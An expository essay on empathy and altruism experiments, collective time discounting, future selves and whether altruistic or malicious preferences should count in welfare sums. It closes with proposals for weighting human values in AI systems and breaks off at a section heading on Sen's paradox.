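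In a 1981 experiment, 44 students watched what they thought was a live broadcast of another student, Elaine, receiving electric shocks. Elaine was working with the experimenters, and the broadcast was a recording. After two rounds, she explained that a childhood trauma had made her unusually sensitive to shocks, and the experimenters asked the student who was watching to take her place. Half the students could leave immediately if they refused, while the others would have to watch eight more rounds. To vary the students' empathy, the researchers gave them a questionnaire in which Elaine's values and interests were either very similar to their own or very different. The shares who agreed to take the shocks were:

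| | Easy to leave | Hard to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine is different (less empathy) | 18% | 64% |
| Elaine is similar (more empathy) | 91% | 82% |

Students who felt little empathy mostly left when they could, as the egoist predicts. Those who felt more empathy helped whether or not it was easy to leave. Each group had only eleven people, but Batson and colleagues found the same pattern in several further experiments. In one experiment that didn't fit the pattern, they described the shocks as clearly painful, and even students with strong empathy tended to leave when it was easy. This is consistent with the hypothesis, since a desire to help can be ultimate but weaker than the desire to avoid pain.

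A better egoist reply is that people who feel for Elaine may expect the memory of her to trouble them after they leave the room, which would give them a selfish reason to help even when they are free to go. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 2009 experiment by Eric Stocks and colleagues that tested this by changing how easy people thought it would be to put the victim out of their minds. People with more empathy still helped when they expected to forget the victim easily.

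Another selfish reason to help is fear of disapproval. Batson's group had students read notes from Janet, a lonely first-year student, and then invited them to spend time with her. Some students believed that Janet and the experimenter would know if they refused. For others, the researchers used sealed envelopes and anonymous forms, and promised that Janet would never learn they had been asked. Students who had tried to imagine Janet's feelings offered her more time than those who had read the notes objectively, even when nobody would know if they refused.

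Sealed envelopes can hide people's choices from others, but many people believe in a god who sees what they do and may punish them for refusing to help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Batson's experiments haven't ruled out fear of divine punishment as a motive. That fear can't explain why atheists help, so comparing them with believers would be one way to test it.

Other psychologists doubt that people who feel empathy see the sufferer as someone separate. Robert Cialdini and colleagues argued in 1997 that people help because they feel at one with the other person, not because they feel empathy. They asked participants to describe the relationship by choosing from pairs of overlapping circles, and to rate how well the word "we" fitted it. But someone who chooses circles that overlap almost completely still believes there are two people, so helping the other isn't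 literally helping oneself. Batson's group repeated the work with what they considered better methods and found that empathy did matter. A 2018 study of 680 people by William McAuliffe and colleagues also strongly supported the link between empathy and helping, though it wasn't designed to show whether the resulting desire to help is ultimate.

Even if every selfish explanation failed, there would still be explanations other than altruism. Someone may help Elaine because they ultimately desire to do their duty or follow their group's customs, and researchers have done much less to test for such desires than for selfish ones. People may also help out of habit, because helping was rewarding in the past, without desiring any further goal.

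Habits and customs are less likely to explain why very young children help others. Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello found that 18-month-olds will cross a room to pick up a clothes peg that an adult has dropped, even if they have to stop playing with a new toy. Children of that age probably don't yet worry about their reputation, but their parents may already have rewarded them for being helpful.

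## How the three distinctions depend on one another

Combining the three distinctions gives eight kinds of preference. In the table below, an outcome is short-term if it would come within a month, and a preference is selfish if its holder ultimately wants what they see as their own benefit. All other preferences are unselfish, including those held for nobody's sake.

| | Selfish | Unselfish |
|---|---|---|
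| Short-term, individual | (a) Mara wants a cigarette now | A passer-by wants to pull a stranger out of a river |
| Long-term, individual | (b) Mara wants to have quit by next year (disputed) | (c) Mara wants her son to finish school; (d) she wants to be the one who pays (disputed); (e) she wants a higher tobacco tax (disputed); (f) she wants the wood to stand after her death (disputed) |
| Short-term, collective | A football club wants to win tonight's match and collect the prize money | A lifeboat crew wants to reach a sinking yacht tonight |
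| Long-term, collective | A fishing cooperative wants to keep outsiders out of its bay for good | A charity wants to end malaria |

All six of Mara's wants are in the individual rows because she is the one who has them. If the electorate votes for the tax, its preference is a separate entry in one of the collective rows, and so is the owners' preference if they have agreed to keep the wood.

Most disputes about Mara's wants are about which column they belong in, because she may want (d), (e) and (f) for her own sake. She may think of the wood as a monument to herself, for example. Her wish to quit belongs in the right-hand column if she mainly wants to spare her son the smoke. A more general objection applies to the collective rows, since anyone who agrees with James Buchanan that only individuals have aims would leave them empty.

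Since every cell has an example, the answer to one question never logically settles the answer to another. The answers could still be connected in other ways, and we can look for these connections by comparing the questions two at a time.

### When patient and impatient people decide together

Suppose Ann has a yearly discount factor of 0.9 and Ben has a factor of 0.5. They can plant a small shared garden now, worth 10 to each of them, or a larger one next year, worth 13.5 to each at that time. They give their views equal weight by averaging their values for each garden. They also consider the same choice with both planting dates two years later.

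| | Value to Ann | Value to Ben | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 now | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 13.5 in year 1 | 12.15 | 6.75 | 9.45 |
| 10 in year 2 | 8.10 | 2.50 | 5.30 |
| 13.5 in year 3 | 9.84 | 1.69 | 5.76 |

Together they choose the small garden if they can have it now, but the larger one if both are two years further off. This pattern looks like present bias, but neither of them is present-biased, since Ann would always wait and Ben never would. Ben cares so little about years 2 and 3 that his objection to waiting hardly affects the average, so the two choose as Ann would. The average weight falls to 70% of its starting value in the first year, to 76% of the previous year's value in the second, and to 81% in the third. This yearly percentage gradually approaches Ann's 90%.

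Jackson and Yariv show in *Collective Dynamic Choice* (2011) that a large enough group can reproduce the hyperbolic curve exactly, although every member discounts exponentially. If the members' discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average weight on a benefit *t* periods away is 1/(1 + *t*).

Their main theorem is that the problem isn't limited to averaging. When people differ in patience, no smooth formula for combining their preferences can meet all three of these conditions:

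- it is efficient, so that if everyone prefers one plan to another, so does the group;
- it is non-dictatorial, so that the group doesn't simply adopt one member's preferences;
- it is time-consistent, which for Jackson and Yariv means that the group's ranking of two plans stays the same when both are delayed equally, and doesn't depend on periods in which the plans are identical.

To meet the third condition, the group needs a single discount factor. The obvious compromise for Ann and Ben is 0.7. But consider a project that brings each of them 47 now, costs each of them 140 next year, and brings each of them 100 the year after:

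- Ben: 47 − 0.5 × 140 + 0.25 × 100 = 2
- Ann: 47 − 0.9 × 140 + 0.81 × 100 = 2
- the group: 47 − 0.7 × 140 + 0.49 × 100 = −2

Ben wants the project for its early benefit and Ann wants it for its late one, but the group rejects it. A similar project exists for any group discount factor between 0.5 and 0.9. A factor outside that range also fails, because it would make the group more or less patient than both of them. The only factors left are Ann's and Ben's own, and choosing either makes that person a dictator.

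Majority voting doesn't solve the problem. Jackson and Yariv give an example with three voters, one who cares only about the present, one with a discount factor of 0.5 and one who doesn't discount at all. With convenient numbers, the three plans they vote on are:

| Benefit in each of three periods | Value at 0 | Value at 0.5 | Value at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady: 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 17.5 | 30 |
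| Late: 11, 4, 16 | 11 | 17 | 31 |
| Early: 12, 4, 13 | 12 | 17.25 | 29 |

The late plan beats the steady one, the early plan beats the late one, and the steady plan beats the early one, each by two votes to one. The voters differ only in patience, but the voter in the middle does not decide the outcome as with the tobacco tax. The votes form a cycle because the plans differ in how they spread benefits over time as well as in how soon they start.

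### Planners in the laboratory

Jackson and Yariv also tested how people make such decisions for others, and published the results in *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab* (2014). Sixty participants acted as planners, each choosing between payoffs for groups of three. The experimenters imposed discount factors by making later benefits worth less money to some members than to others, so nobody had to wait. In one pair of choices, the payoffs in cents to two of the members were:

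| | Member with a factor of 0.2 | Member with a factor of 0.9 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105 at once | 105 | 105 | 210 |
| 160 one period later | 32 | 144 | 176 |
| 105 one period later | 21 | 95 | 116 |
| 160 two periods later | 6 | 130 | 136 |

The third member received 80 whatever the planner chose. A planner who wanted the largest total would take the 105 in the first choice and the 160 in the second, and more than a third of the planners did. Across all such pairs of choices, three quarters of the planners showed a present bias and only one, less than 2%, was time-consistent. Slightly under a third chose as if they cared only about the total, while the others also avoided unequal payoffs.

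Adding up the interests of people who differ in patience is enough to produce these results. The planners' own impatience can't explain them, because the planners were choosing among amounts of money that other people would receive on the same day.

Researchers who estimate patience from a group's average choices may therefore find a present bias that none of its members has. Averaging doesn't explain the Berkeley students' present bias over work, though, because they changed their own earlier decisions.

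### Letting the group's weights change

A group can keep to its plans if it lets the weight it gives each member change over time. Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, argue that Jackson and Yariv's third condition combines two requirements. Stationarity means that delaying both options equally doesn't change how the group ranks them today. Time invariance means that the group uses the same ranking whatever the date. A third property, time consistency in the ordinary sense, means that the group later wants to carry out the plan it made earlier. Any two of these properties imply the other. A group whose members differ in patience can't have stationarity, so it can't have both of the others, but it can stay time-consistent by giving up time invariance.

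Ann and Ben planned to wait for the larger garden in year 3. If they again give their views equal weight when year 2 arrives, they will change their minds and take the small one. But they could instead keep the weights that year 2 had in their original plan, 0.81 for Ann and 0.25 for Ben, or about 76% and 24% of the total. The larger garden is then worth

13.5 × (0.76 × 0.9 + 0.24 × 0.5) ≈ 10.9,

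which is more than 10, so they wait as planned. By year 10, Ann has 99.7% of the weight. Ben got his way about the first garden, and in return he has almost no say later.

Millner and Heal defend this arrangement with the example of Ada and Bertha, twins who share an inheritance equally at 60. Ada spends hers quickly and Bertha saves. Ten years later, a planner who still gives the twins equal weight and ignores the past would take some of Bertha's savings and give them to Ada. Most people would find this unfair and want the planner to respect the original division.

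The argument is weaker when the members of the group change. If a country discovers oil, each generation will decide how much to extract by weighing the views of the people then alive, and has no reason to accept the weights an earlier generation chose. Millner and Heal think time invariance describes such decisions better, so reversals are likely. They don't claim that time invariance is the right way to treat later generations.

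They also object that the laboratory planners never had a chance to change their minds. Each made one-off choices between fixed plans, so the experiment tested stationarity. To test consistency, the experimenters would have had to carry out the first part of a plan and then ask the planner to choose again. This objection is correct, so the 2% figure shows only that planners nearly always violated stationarity, which anyone who takes account of both patient and impatient people must do. They might still have kept to their plans. A 2014 study of household spending by Abi Adams and colleagues found that many households behaved as if their members' weights shifted in the way consistency requires, which gives this possibility some support.

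A group's patience depends on how patient its members are, how it combines their views, and whether it starts afresh at each date. Bargaining also affects the group's patience because it tends to favour the more patient side.

### Future selves as other people

Mara's wish to have quit by next year may seem selfish because she will be the one who benefits. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit argued that concern for one's own distant future is more like concern for others than we usually assume. His example is a boy who starts smoking, knowing but hardly caring that it may cause him great suffering in fifty years. The boy regards his older self much as most people regard a stranger.

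Parfit meant that the old man will be only weakly connected to his younger self, not that he will literally be someone else. Memories, intentions and character connect a person to their later selves, but these connections weaken over the years. If they are what give us reason to care about our own future, it can be reasonable to care less about a distant, weakly connected self. Parfit concluded that, since it would be wrong to give a stranger lung disease for a few pleasant evenings, it may also be wrong, not just foolish, to do it to one's older self.

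The formulas for impatience and altruism have the same structure. If Mara is 35 and has a yearly discount factor of 0.97, her pleasures and pains at 70 get about a third of the weight of today's. If she gives a close friend's present happiness half the weight of her own, it counts for more than her own happiness at 70.

The economist Bryan Caplan defines selfishness in a way that rules this out. In *What Does Selfishness Require of Us?*, he describes a perfectly selfish person as someone who puts no direct weight on other people's utility and values a unit of satisfaction equally whenever it comes, discounting only for the chance of dying first. By this standard, Mara isn't selfish enough when she smokes, because she sacrifices her own greater good for a small pleasure.

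Caplan and Parfit have different ideas of the self. For Caplan, the self is a person's whole life, so someone who neglects their later years is mistaken about their own interests. Parfit asks why someone should be neutral between the parts of their own life but not between their life and other people's, a question the philosopher Henry Sidgwick raised in 1874. One answer is that Mara at 70 will have had the pleasure of the cigarettes, whereas a stranger who breathes in the smoke gets nothing in return. That answer works only if a pleasure at 35 compensates someone for an illness at 70, which Parfit would question when the two selves have little in common.

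There is some evidence that people think in Parfit's way. Daniel Bartels and Lance Rips reported in 2010 that people discounted future benefits less over periods in which they expected to stay psychologically similar. When asked to time benefits and costs for fictional characters who would go through a life-changing event, people preferred the benefits to come before the event and the costs after it, as if the later person had less claim to the benefits and were a better choice to bear the costs.

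Mara's wish to quit is selfish by the table's definition if she thinks of the healthy woman next year as herself. Most people think of their future selves this way a year ahead, but they may be less sure forty years ahead. A preference can therefore be harder to classify as selfish or unselfish the further off its outcome is.

### Generosity and social distance

If future selves are like other people, we might expect people to discount both in a similar way. In *Social Discounting* (2006), the psychologists Bryan Jones and Howard Rachlin asked people to imagine a list of the hundred people closest to them, with the dearest at number 1 and a mere acquaintance at number 100. Participants then chose between a sum for themselves alone and $75 each for themselves and person *N*. The amount they would forgo to give that person $75 followed the formula

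75/(1 + *kN*),

which is the hyperbolic formula for delay with a place on the list instead of a length of time. If *k* is 0.05, someone would forgo about $71 for the first person on the list, $50 for the tenth and $12.50 for the hundredth.

The similarity between the two curves is weak evidence that they have the same cause. Enke and colleagues found that difficult questions alone can produce curves of this shape, and questions about person 43 are difficult. The shape also depends on treating places on a list as distances, but person 20 may not be twice as distant as person 10.

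Comparing the same people's answers to both kinds of question gives stronger evidence. Story, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020), in *Social discounting of pain*, cite earlier studies in which people who were impatient for rewards also tended to be more selfish. They asked 67 people about hypothetical medical treatments that would cause half an hour of pain. Both kinds of discounting worked differently for pain than for money. All but three participants tended to prefer the pain sooner, even if that made it worse, and people were more willing to suffer themselves than to let someone close to them suffer. This concern faded quickly with social distance.

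Story and colleagues had expected people who wanted to get pain over with to be more altruistic, because suffering now spares one's future self the dread of waiting. Instead, these people's concern for others fell more steeply with distance. They may simply have disliked waiting, which would make them impatient in the same sense as people who want money now. The correlation was weak, and participants only imagined the pain.

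Other experiments have tested whether people's patience depends on who benefits, and whether their generosity depends on when. If the two were independent, we could write the value of a payment of *x* to Ann and *y* to a stranger after a delay of *t* as

δᵗ × (*x* + *ay*).

Delaying both payments equally would then not change how Ann divides the money, because δᵗ multiplies both. But in *Future altruism* (2011), Richard Yi and colleagues found that people became more generous when both rewards came later. *Delaying rewards has greater effect on altruism* (2017) confirmed this with Polish students. The students were generous to the person closest to them whatever the delay, but became more generous to socially distant people as the delay grew.

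Parfit's view may explain this. A delay makes Ann's future self more like a stranger to her, but it doesn't make an actual stranger any more distant, so the gap between the two narrows. People may also just find it easier to be generous with money they won't miss for years, particularly when the money is hypothetical.

People's patience also depends on who benefits. In *Decisions for Others Become Less Impulsive the Further Away They Are* (2012), people chose between a smaller sum soon and $1,000 later, for themselves and for relatives. They chose more patiently for more distant relatives, possibly because they didn't feel other people's temptations. Ann may therefore need separate discount factors for herself, her brother and a stranger.

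### Are patient people more generous?

These experiments concern how patience and generosity work within a person. The Global Preference Survey addressed a separate question, whether patient people are also generous, with data from about 80,000 people in 76 countries. It measured patience by offering choices between a payment today and a larger one in twelve months, and by asking people how willing they were to give something up now to benefit later. It measured altruism by asking how willing they were to give to good causes and how much of an unexpected €1,000 they would donate, with amounts adjusted to each country.

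Within countries, patience and altruism had a correlation of 0.098. If both traits follow a bell curve, about 53% of people with above-average patience also have above-average altruism, compared with 50% if the traits were unrelated. The correlation was clearly different from zero in 47 of the 76 countries. Between countries, the correlation was −0.01, so more patient populations were not more altruistic on average.

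Imprecise answers make correlations look smaller than they are. Repeated measurements of a similar trait, willingness to take risks, correlate at about 0.6. If the measures of patience and altruism are equally imprecise, the true correlation between them is about 0.16, which is still low. But some of that correlation may come from respondents who choose high numbers whatever the question. All fifteen correlations among the six traits in the survey were positive, and patience correlated slightly more with willingness to take revenge and punish unfairness (0.112) than with altruism.

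A related idea is that people are generous on impulse and become selfish when they stop to think. If so, many unselfish preferences would be short-term in the sense that they don't last. David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak supported this idea in 2012 with experiments in which people in groups of four each decided how much money to put into a shared fund. People who had to decide within ten seconds gave more than people who had to wait at least that long.

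In 2017, 21 laboratories repeated one of these experiments and found no such effect. People under time pressure gave 0.4 percentage points less than those who had to wait, compared with 8.6 points more in the original data. The laboratories reproduced the original pattern, with a difference of about 10 points, only when they left out everyone who had missed the time limit, about two thirds of the people under pressure. But people who decide in time may differ from those who don't, for example because they understand the game faster or had already made up their minds. The 10-point difference could therefore come from comparing different kinds of people rather than from how quickly they decided.

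Neither finding supports treating "short-term" and "selfish" as two names for one trait. Patient misers and impulsive givers are both common.

### Loyal members of selfish groups

A union member who gives up a month's pay to strike for colleagues' higher wages may be acting unselfishly, but the union may be seeking those wages at the expense of customers and of workers outside it. The theologian Reinhold Niebuhr argued in *Moral Man and Immoral Society* (1932) that patriotism similarly turns the unselfishness of individuals into the selfishness of nations, on a larger scale.

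A 2008 experiment by Nir Halevy, Gary Bornstein and Lilach Sagiv shows how this can happen. Participants belonged to one of two groups of three, and each had tokens worth 2 apiece if they kept them. They could instead put a token into a fund that paid 1 to each member of their own group and took 1 from each member of the other. For each token, the effects compared with keeping it were:

| | Effect of giving one token |
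|---|---|
| The giver | −1 |
| The giver's two teammates together | +2 |
| The giver's group as a whole | +1 |
| The other group | −3 |

The giver makes a sacrifice for teammates, and the group gains at the expense of outsiders. Together, the six people lose 2. To find out what the givers wanted, the experimenters let some participants choose between this fund and one that helped their own group just as much but didn't affect the other group. Most contributions went to the harmless fund. The givers seem to have been motivated mainly by loyalty to teammates rather than hostility to outsiders, but when the harmful fund was the only way to help teammates, their giving left outsiders worse off.

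A group can also be less selfish than its members. Everyone at a charity that fights malaria could be working only for their salary, while the charity consistently puts its patients' interests above its own survival. We therefore can't infer how selfish a group is from how selfish its members are, or vice versa.

The same preference can be selfish or unselfish depending on whom we count as its holder. Mara's wish for her son to finish school is unselfish if we treat it as hers, but selfish if we treat it as her household's, which includes him. Families, unions and nations can all be selfish in this sense while their members care deeply about one another.

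Sometimes a group's preference is neither selfish nor unselfish. Suppose the tobacco tax passes with the votes of non-smokers who want cleaner air for themselves, parents who want to protect their children, and people who think the state needs the money. By majority rule the electorate prefers the tax, but not for the sake of any one person or thing. A group can have a motive if, like the kind List and Pettit describe, it has aims of its own that it keeps to over time, but a group preference that only summarises votes has no motive behind it. The third question therefore depends on the second, because a preference can be selfish or unselfish only if its holder has reasons for wanting the outcome.

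### Describing values by two numbers

Beyond Singularity (2025), in *Beyond Short-Termism*, proposes that we describe values by a time horizon, δ, and a moral scope, *w*, and use them to guide AI systems. The pseudonymous author began by noticing two kinds of intelligent people, those who pursue immediate personal gain and those who consider society and the long term. An AI system would choose the action with the largest sum of

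δᵗ × *w*ᵢ × *v*ᵢ(*t*),

where *v*ᵢ(*t*) is how well person or group *i* fares at time *t*. A δ above 1 gives later outcomes more weight than earlier ones, to make up for people's bias towards the present.

One example is the decision whether to build a hydroelectric dam. With a δ of 0.9 and a weight of 0.2 on distant people, the system recommends building it for the cheap energy and jobs. With a δ of 1.02 and weights of 1 on oneself, 1.3 on animals and 1.4 on future generations, it recommends against building because of the ecological damage.

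Making these weights explicit helps people who disagree about the dam see whether they disagree about the future, about animals or about the facts. But *w* is a list of weights, not a single number, so two people could have equally broad concern on average while one cares about foreigners and the other about cattle.

The author acknowledges that the two parameters also overlap, because people in future generations live later and are also other people. In the second version of the dam example, they count extra on both grounds. After 50 years, δᵗ is about 2.7, so a benefit to someone in a future generation has 2.7 × 1.4 ≈ 3.8 times the weight of the same benefit to oneself today. After 250 years, it has about 200 times the weight. The author suggests statistical checks for overlap and, in reply to a comment, a further factor that shrinks as predictions become less certain. This factor would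 limit the influence of remote forecasts, but it wouldn't settle whether a person in 2076 should count extra for living later, for being someone else, or for both.

The formula is also inaccurate as a description of what people value, because it applies one δ to everyone, whereas people are more patient on behalf of distant relatives than for themselves and more generous when the money comes later. The two kinds of people who inspired it do not represent the population well, since patience and altruism are almost unrelated in the survey data.

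The formula has no term for who holds the values. The author would have an assembly of experts set the ranges for δ and *w*, and let feedback from the public adjust them continuously. If that meant averaging people's discount factors, the system could reject projects that everyone wants, as the factor of 0.7 did for Ann and Ben. If it averaged their valuations instead, it would look present-biased even if none of the people were. It could avoid changing its plans by letting the weights on different people's views shift over time, but someone would first have to choose the date from which time is counted.

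## Deciding which preferences to count

Anyone who adds up preferences can count all of them or leave some out. Counting them all means nobody has to judge what other people want. But many preferences are about other people's lives, and adding them to those people's own preferences can produce a total that nobody would want to act on.

### Alice and Bob's larger flat

In *Benefit-Cost in a Benevolent Society*, Bergstrom (2004) imagines a couple, Alice and Bob, who live together but keep their money separate. For an extra $250 a month, they could move to a flat with a study for Alice and a lounge for Bob. Each would pay $100 a month for their own room. Neither would use the other's room, but each would pay $50 a month for the other to have it. If we count only the value of their own rooms, the benefits come to $200 and they should stay. If we also count what each would pay for the other's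 room, the benefits come to $300 and they should move.

Suppose they move and split the extra rent. Each pays $125 for a room worth $100, losing $25. Each also minds the other's loss half as much as their own, which adds $12.50, so each is $37.50 worse off. The $300 is misleading because it includes Alice's pleasure in Bob's lounge but not her regret that he has to pay for it. If we include this regret for both of them, the cost rises from $250 to $375, and the flat is again too expensive.

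If we count people's concern for others' benefits, we must therefore also count their concern for others' costs. In this example, concern for others raises benefits and costs by half, so leaving it out of both gives the same answer.

The mistake can be large. Bergstrom cites a survey by Viscusi, Magat and Forrest in Greensboro, North Carolina. On average, people there would pay about five times as much to reduce a hazard for everyone in the state as to reduce it for themselves alone.

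If an analyst asked Alice and Bob what they would pay for the larger flat, each would say $150. Bergstrom suggests asking what each would pay for their own benefits. This doesn't work for whooping cranes, which most people never see. People who say what they would pay for 10% more cranes may be thinking of a donation that would achieve this by itself, or of a tax that everyone would pay. Bergstrom thinks researchers should ask about the tax. When Stevens, More and Glass asked people why they would pay to restore animal populations, about 40% said they wanted to do their fair share. Others expected to enjoy having contributed to a good cause. This feeling, called a warm glow, doesn't show how much they value the animals.

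Even a precise question can produce misleading answers. According to *On Misrepresentation of Altruistic Preferences in Discrete-Choice Experiments* (Johansson and Kriström, 2021), a pure altruist who answers yes or no to a fixed price may overstate or understate what a project is worth to them. Suppose the lounge were worth $200 to Bob and the extra rent were $110 each. Alice would say yes because Bob would gain $90, although she would lose $10 herself. If the lounge were worth only $50 to Bob and the extra rent were $90 each, she would say no because he would lose $40, although she would gain $10.

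*Altruism in cost-benefit analysis* (Johansson, 1992) derives rules for several kinds of altruism. According to Bergstrom, Johansson suggests asking people what they would pay for a project if everyone else paid exactly what it was worth to them. Nobody else would then gain or lose, so Alice would have no reason to adjust her answer for Bob's sake.

### Caring about one part of another person's life

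Concern for others cancels out in this way only if it is pure altruism, meaning that Alice cares about Bob's room and Bob's money in the same proportions as he does. Suppose she still values his lounge at $50 but gives his money a different weight, *k*, and he feels the same way about her. Each then gains 150 from the move and loses half the rent, multiplied by 1 + *k*. They both benefit if the extra rent is less than 300/(1 + *k*):

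| Weight on the other's money (*k*) | Highest extra rent worth paying |
|---|---|
| 0 | $300 |
| 0.25 | $240 |
| 0.5 | $200 |

If *k* is 0, they should count the full $300. Jones-Lee (1991), in *Altruism and the value of other people's safety*, proves a similar result for projects that save lives. In a utilitarian framework, what people would pay for others' safety should count in full if and only if safety is the only part of others' lives they care about. Bergstrom describes the right value for safety-focused concern as intermediate, which fits people who care mostly about others' safety but also a little about others' money, as in the middle row.

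The distinction matters for road building, because greater safety accounts for about half the estimated benefits of Swedish road projects. *Benevolence and the value of road safety* (Andersson and Lindberg, 2009) reports a 1998 survey in the city of Örebro that tried to separate the two kinds of concern. It asked people whether they would rent an imaginary device that would protect a friend or relative from serious traffic accidents. Those who said yes then chose whether to buy the person a voucher of the same value, to spend on the device or on anything else. Someone who cares only about the person's safety should refuse to buy the voucher, while a pure altruist should be willing to buy it.

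Andersson and Lindberg found that people would pay for the safety of children, relatives and friends. Yet they would pay less for a public programme that protected everyone in the city than for a device that protected only themselves. Concern for others should have made them willing to pay more for the programme. People may have doubted that the programme would work or disliked a compulsory fee.

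The economist Michael Hanemann objects that altruism is as legitimate a reason for valuing something as any other. In a passage quoted in Chang's *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (2000), he notes that economists who estimated the demand for fish before the Second Vatican Council never excluded Catholics for eating it out of duty. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks altruistic motives shouldn't count, but Bergstrom's argument is about missing costs. The Catholics paid for their own fish, whereas Alice's $50 leaves out what Bob would pay for his lounge.

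Hanemann's point is stronger when a wish doesn't duplicate anyone else's. If a walker wants a valley to stay unspoiled, but not for anyone's sake, counting that wish doesn't count any benefit twice.

Bergstrom also found that counting only private values can make us reject changes that everyone would accept. Suppose Bob needs a treatment that costs $60, and he has only $40. Alice gets no private benefit from it, so the private values total at most $40, which is less than the cost, and the treatment fails the test. But if she would give $50 to see him well, they could pay $30 each and both benefit. Passing the test guarantees that some way of sharing the cost would benefit everyone, but failing it doesn't prove that no such way exists. For small changes in the amount of a public good, Bergstrom proves that we can tell from private values alone whether to increase or decrease it, given some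 standard assumptions and provided that no transfer of money alone could benefit everyone.

### Dworkin's external preferences

The philosopher Ronald Dworkin wanted to leave out preferences about others for a different reason. He thought counting them was unfair. Chang explains that Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, for one's own enjoyment of goods or opportunities, from external preferences, for what other people do or get. A white applicant to a law school that excludes black people may have a personal preference for the policy because it improves his own chances, and may also have an external preference for it out of contempt for black people.

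Suppose Ann and Ben both want the only free allotment in their village. It is worth 10 to Ann and 8 to Ben, but Ben has five friends who would each gain 1 from seeing him get it. Ben wins by 13 to 10 because more people like him. Dworkin thought utilitarianism was appealing because it treats everyone's wishes equally, but if Ann's chances depend on her popularity, the village no longer treats her as an equal.

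Dworkin called this double counting, but Alice and Bob's analyst made a different mistake. Even if we included every loss to Ann and Ben, and their friends' concern about those losses, Ben would still benefit from having more friends. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that ignoring external preferences is what denies people equal treatment, since the friends' wishes are wishes too. Dworkin later explained that he meant "double counting" only as a summary of the argument.

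Dworkin's other argument concerns a Nazi who wants Aryans to get more of what they want, and Jews less, because of who they are. Dworkin argued that because utilitarians believe everyone's preferences deserve equal weight, they can't treat this preference as just another taste. *External Preferences and Liberal Equality* (1994) doubts that counting it would be a contradiction. If the Nazi's side won the count, its victory would depend on the utilitarian procedure, which the Nazi rejects. Chang agrees that there may be no contradiction, but thinks that a utilitarian who counts political opinions becomes partly a pollster, carrying out popular theories while believing them false.

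### Malice

The case for excluding a preference is strongest when it is a desire for others to suffer. Amartya Sen compares two policies with the same effect on everyone's utility. In one, the government taxes a rich person to help a poor one. In the other, it lets the poor person torture the rich one for pleasure. If only utilities matter, the two policies are equally good.

The philosopher R. M. Hare replied to cases like this that nobody's cruel desires are strong enough to outweigh the suffering they would cause. But as Chang points out, the weak desires of many people can together outweigh it. If each bigot would gain 1 from expelling a minority and each victim would lose 1,000, expulsion raises the total once there are more than 1,000 bigots for every victim. Counting the bigots' satisfaction at 1% of its strength only raises the threshold to 100,000.

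John Harsanyi, whose theorem supports adding up utilities, excluded preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice from the sum. In a chapter of Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982), he argued that our duties to others rest on goodwill towards them, which can't oblige us to help one person hurt another. He wrote that people with such desires still belong to the moral community, but that the hostile part of their personality is excluded from it.

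The political theorist Robert Goodin calls this kind of exclusion "laundering" preferences. He thinks our reasons for adding up preferences can justify it. If we add them up because everyone matters, we have grounds for ignoring a preference that some people not matter. This requires us to be consistent about why we consult people, but not to decide what is good for them.

### What goes wrong when we filter

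Harsanyi at first counted kind preferences, but he later agreed with Dworkin that all external preferences should be excluded. Oddly, Dworkin's rule would count Mara's wish for a cigarette but not her wish for her son to finish school. His schooling would count only to the extent that he wanted it himself.

There is a case for discarding even kind preferences. Suppose two children need the same operation and a hospital can treat only one of them this week. One is an orphan and the other has ten devoted relatives. Few people would want the relatives' wishes to decide which child is treated. If everyone cared equally about everyone else, counting kind preferences would rarely change the result, because it would raise all gains and losses in the same proportion. But people care about some more than others, so counting these preferences puts the orphan at a disadvantage.

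But it would be absurd to stop Alice from paying for Bob's treatment because her reason is external, so Dworkin's rule goes too far here. He would even exclude the preference of someone who consumes less so that others can have more. Chang objects that a planner who followed this rule would have to treat recycling as a distortion and try to reduce it. The economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell give the example of an opera singer who performs only because she enjoys pleasing the audience. If her pleasure didn't count, she shouldn't perform. Chang's solution is to respect people's moral and altruistic reasons when they make decisions about their own lives, but not when they want to impose those reasons on others. Alice can then spend her own money on Bob, but her affection doesn't move him up the hospital's list.

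Even this rule requires us to separate personal preferences from external ones. Riley (2008), in *The Interpretation of Maximizing Utilitarianism*, quotes Dworkin himself as saying that the two are sometimes "inextricably tied together". For example, a man who wants neighbours of his own race has a preference about both his own street and where other people may live. According to Riley, Harsanyi accepted that the two may be inseparable, but thought we could still refuse to count choices that are unfair in content. To do that, we need a theory of fairness before we can start counting. The distinction between personal and external preferences also depends on what counts as a good for the person who holds them, which was also a problem in defining selfishness.

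Someone also has to sort the preferences, and that person may be prejudiced too. Ballots don't show why people voted as they did. Dworkin's answer was to give people rights that a majority can't override, such as freedom of speech and sexual freedom. These rights cover the subjects on which votes are most likely to reflect external preferences, so nobody has to examine each voter's motives. The method is crude because it also defeats majorities who have good personal reasons. Sen and Williams raise a more basic doubt, which is that using utilitarianism to make public decisions assumes a supreme body that chooses for the whole society. A state may divide power so that no such body exists.

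### Russell's filter for machines

In *Provably Beneficial AI*, Russell describes machines whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences, which they learn about by observing human behaviour. Because some human preferences are nasty, he proposes giving no weight to sadism, envy and pride.

This is hard because behaviour may show only the combined effect of kindness and envy. In the earlier example of envy and pride, Ann gave her own well-being a weight of 1.4 and Ben's a weight of −0.1, although she was fond of him. If a machine replaced the −0.1 with 0, it would discard her affection along with her envy. It would also keep her weight on herself at 1.4, so envious people would get more than their share. Removing only envy and pride would give weights of 1 and 0.3, but the machine would need other evidence to find those weights, such as how Ann treats Ben when she doesn't know how well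 off he is.

Some wishes also look like envy or pride without being malicious. A nurse may object that a colleague earns more for the same work, and a runner may want to win a race. Harsanyi's argument about goodwill gives no reason to ignore the nurse's objection, and ignoring the runner's wish would be strange.

### Sen's paradox of the Paretian liberal

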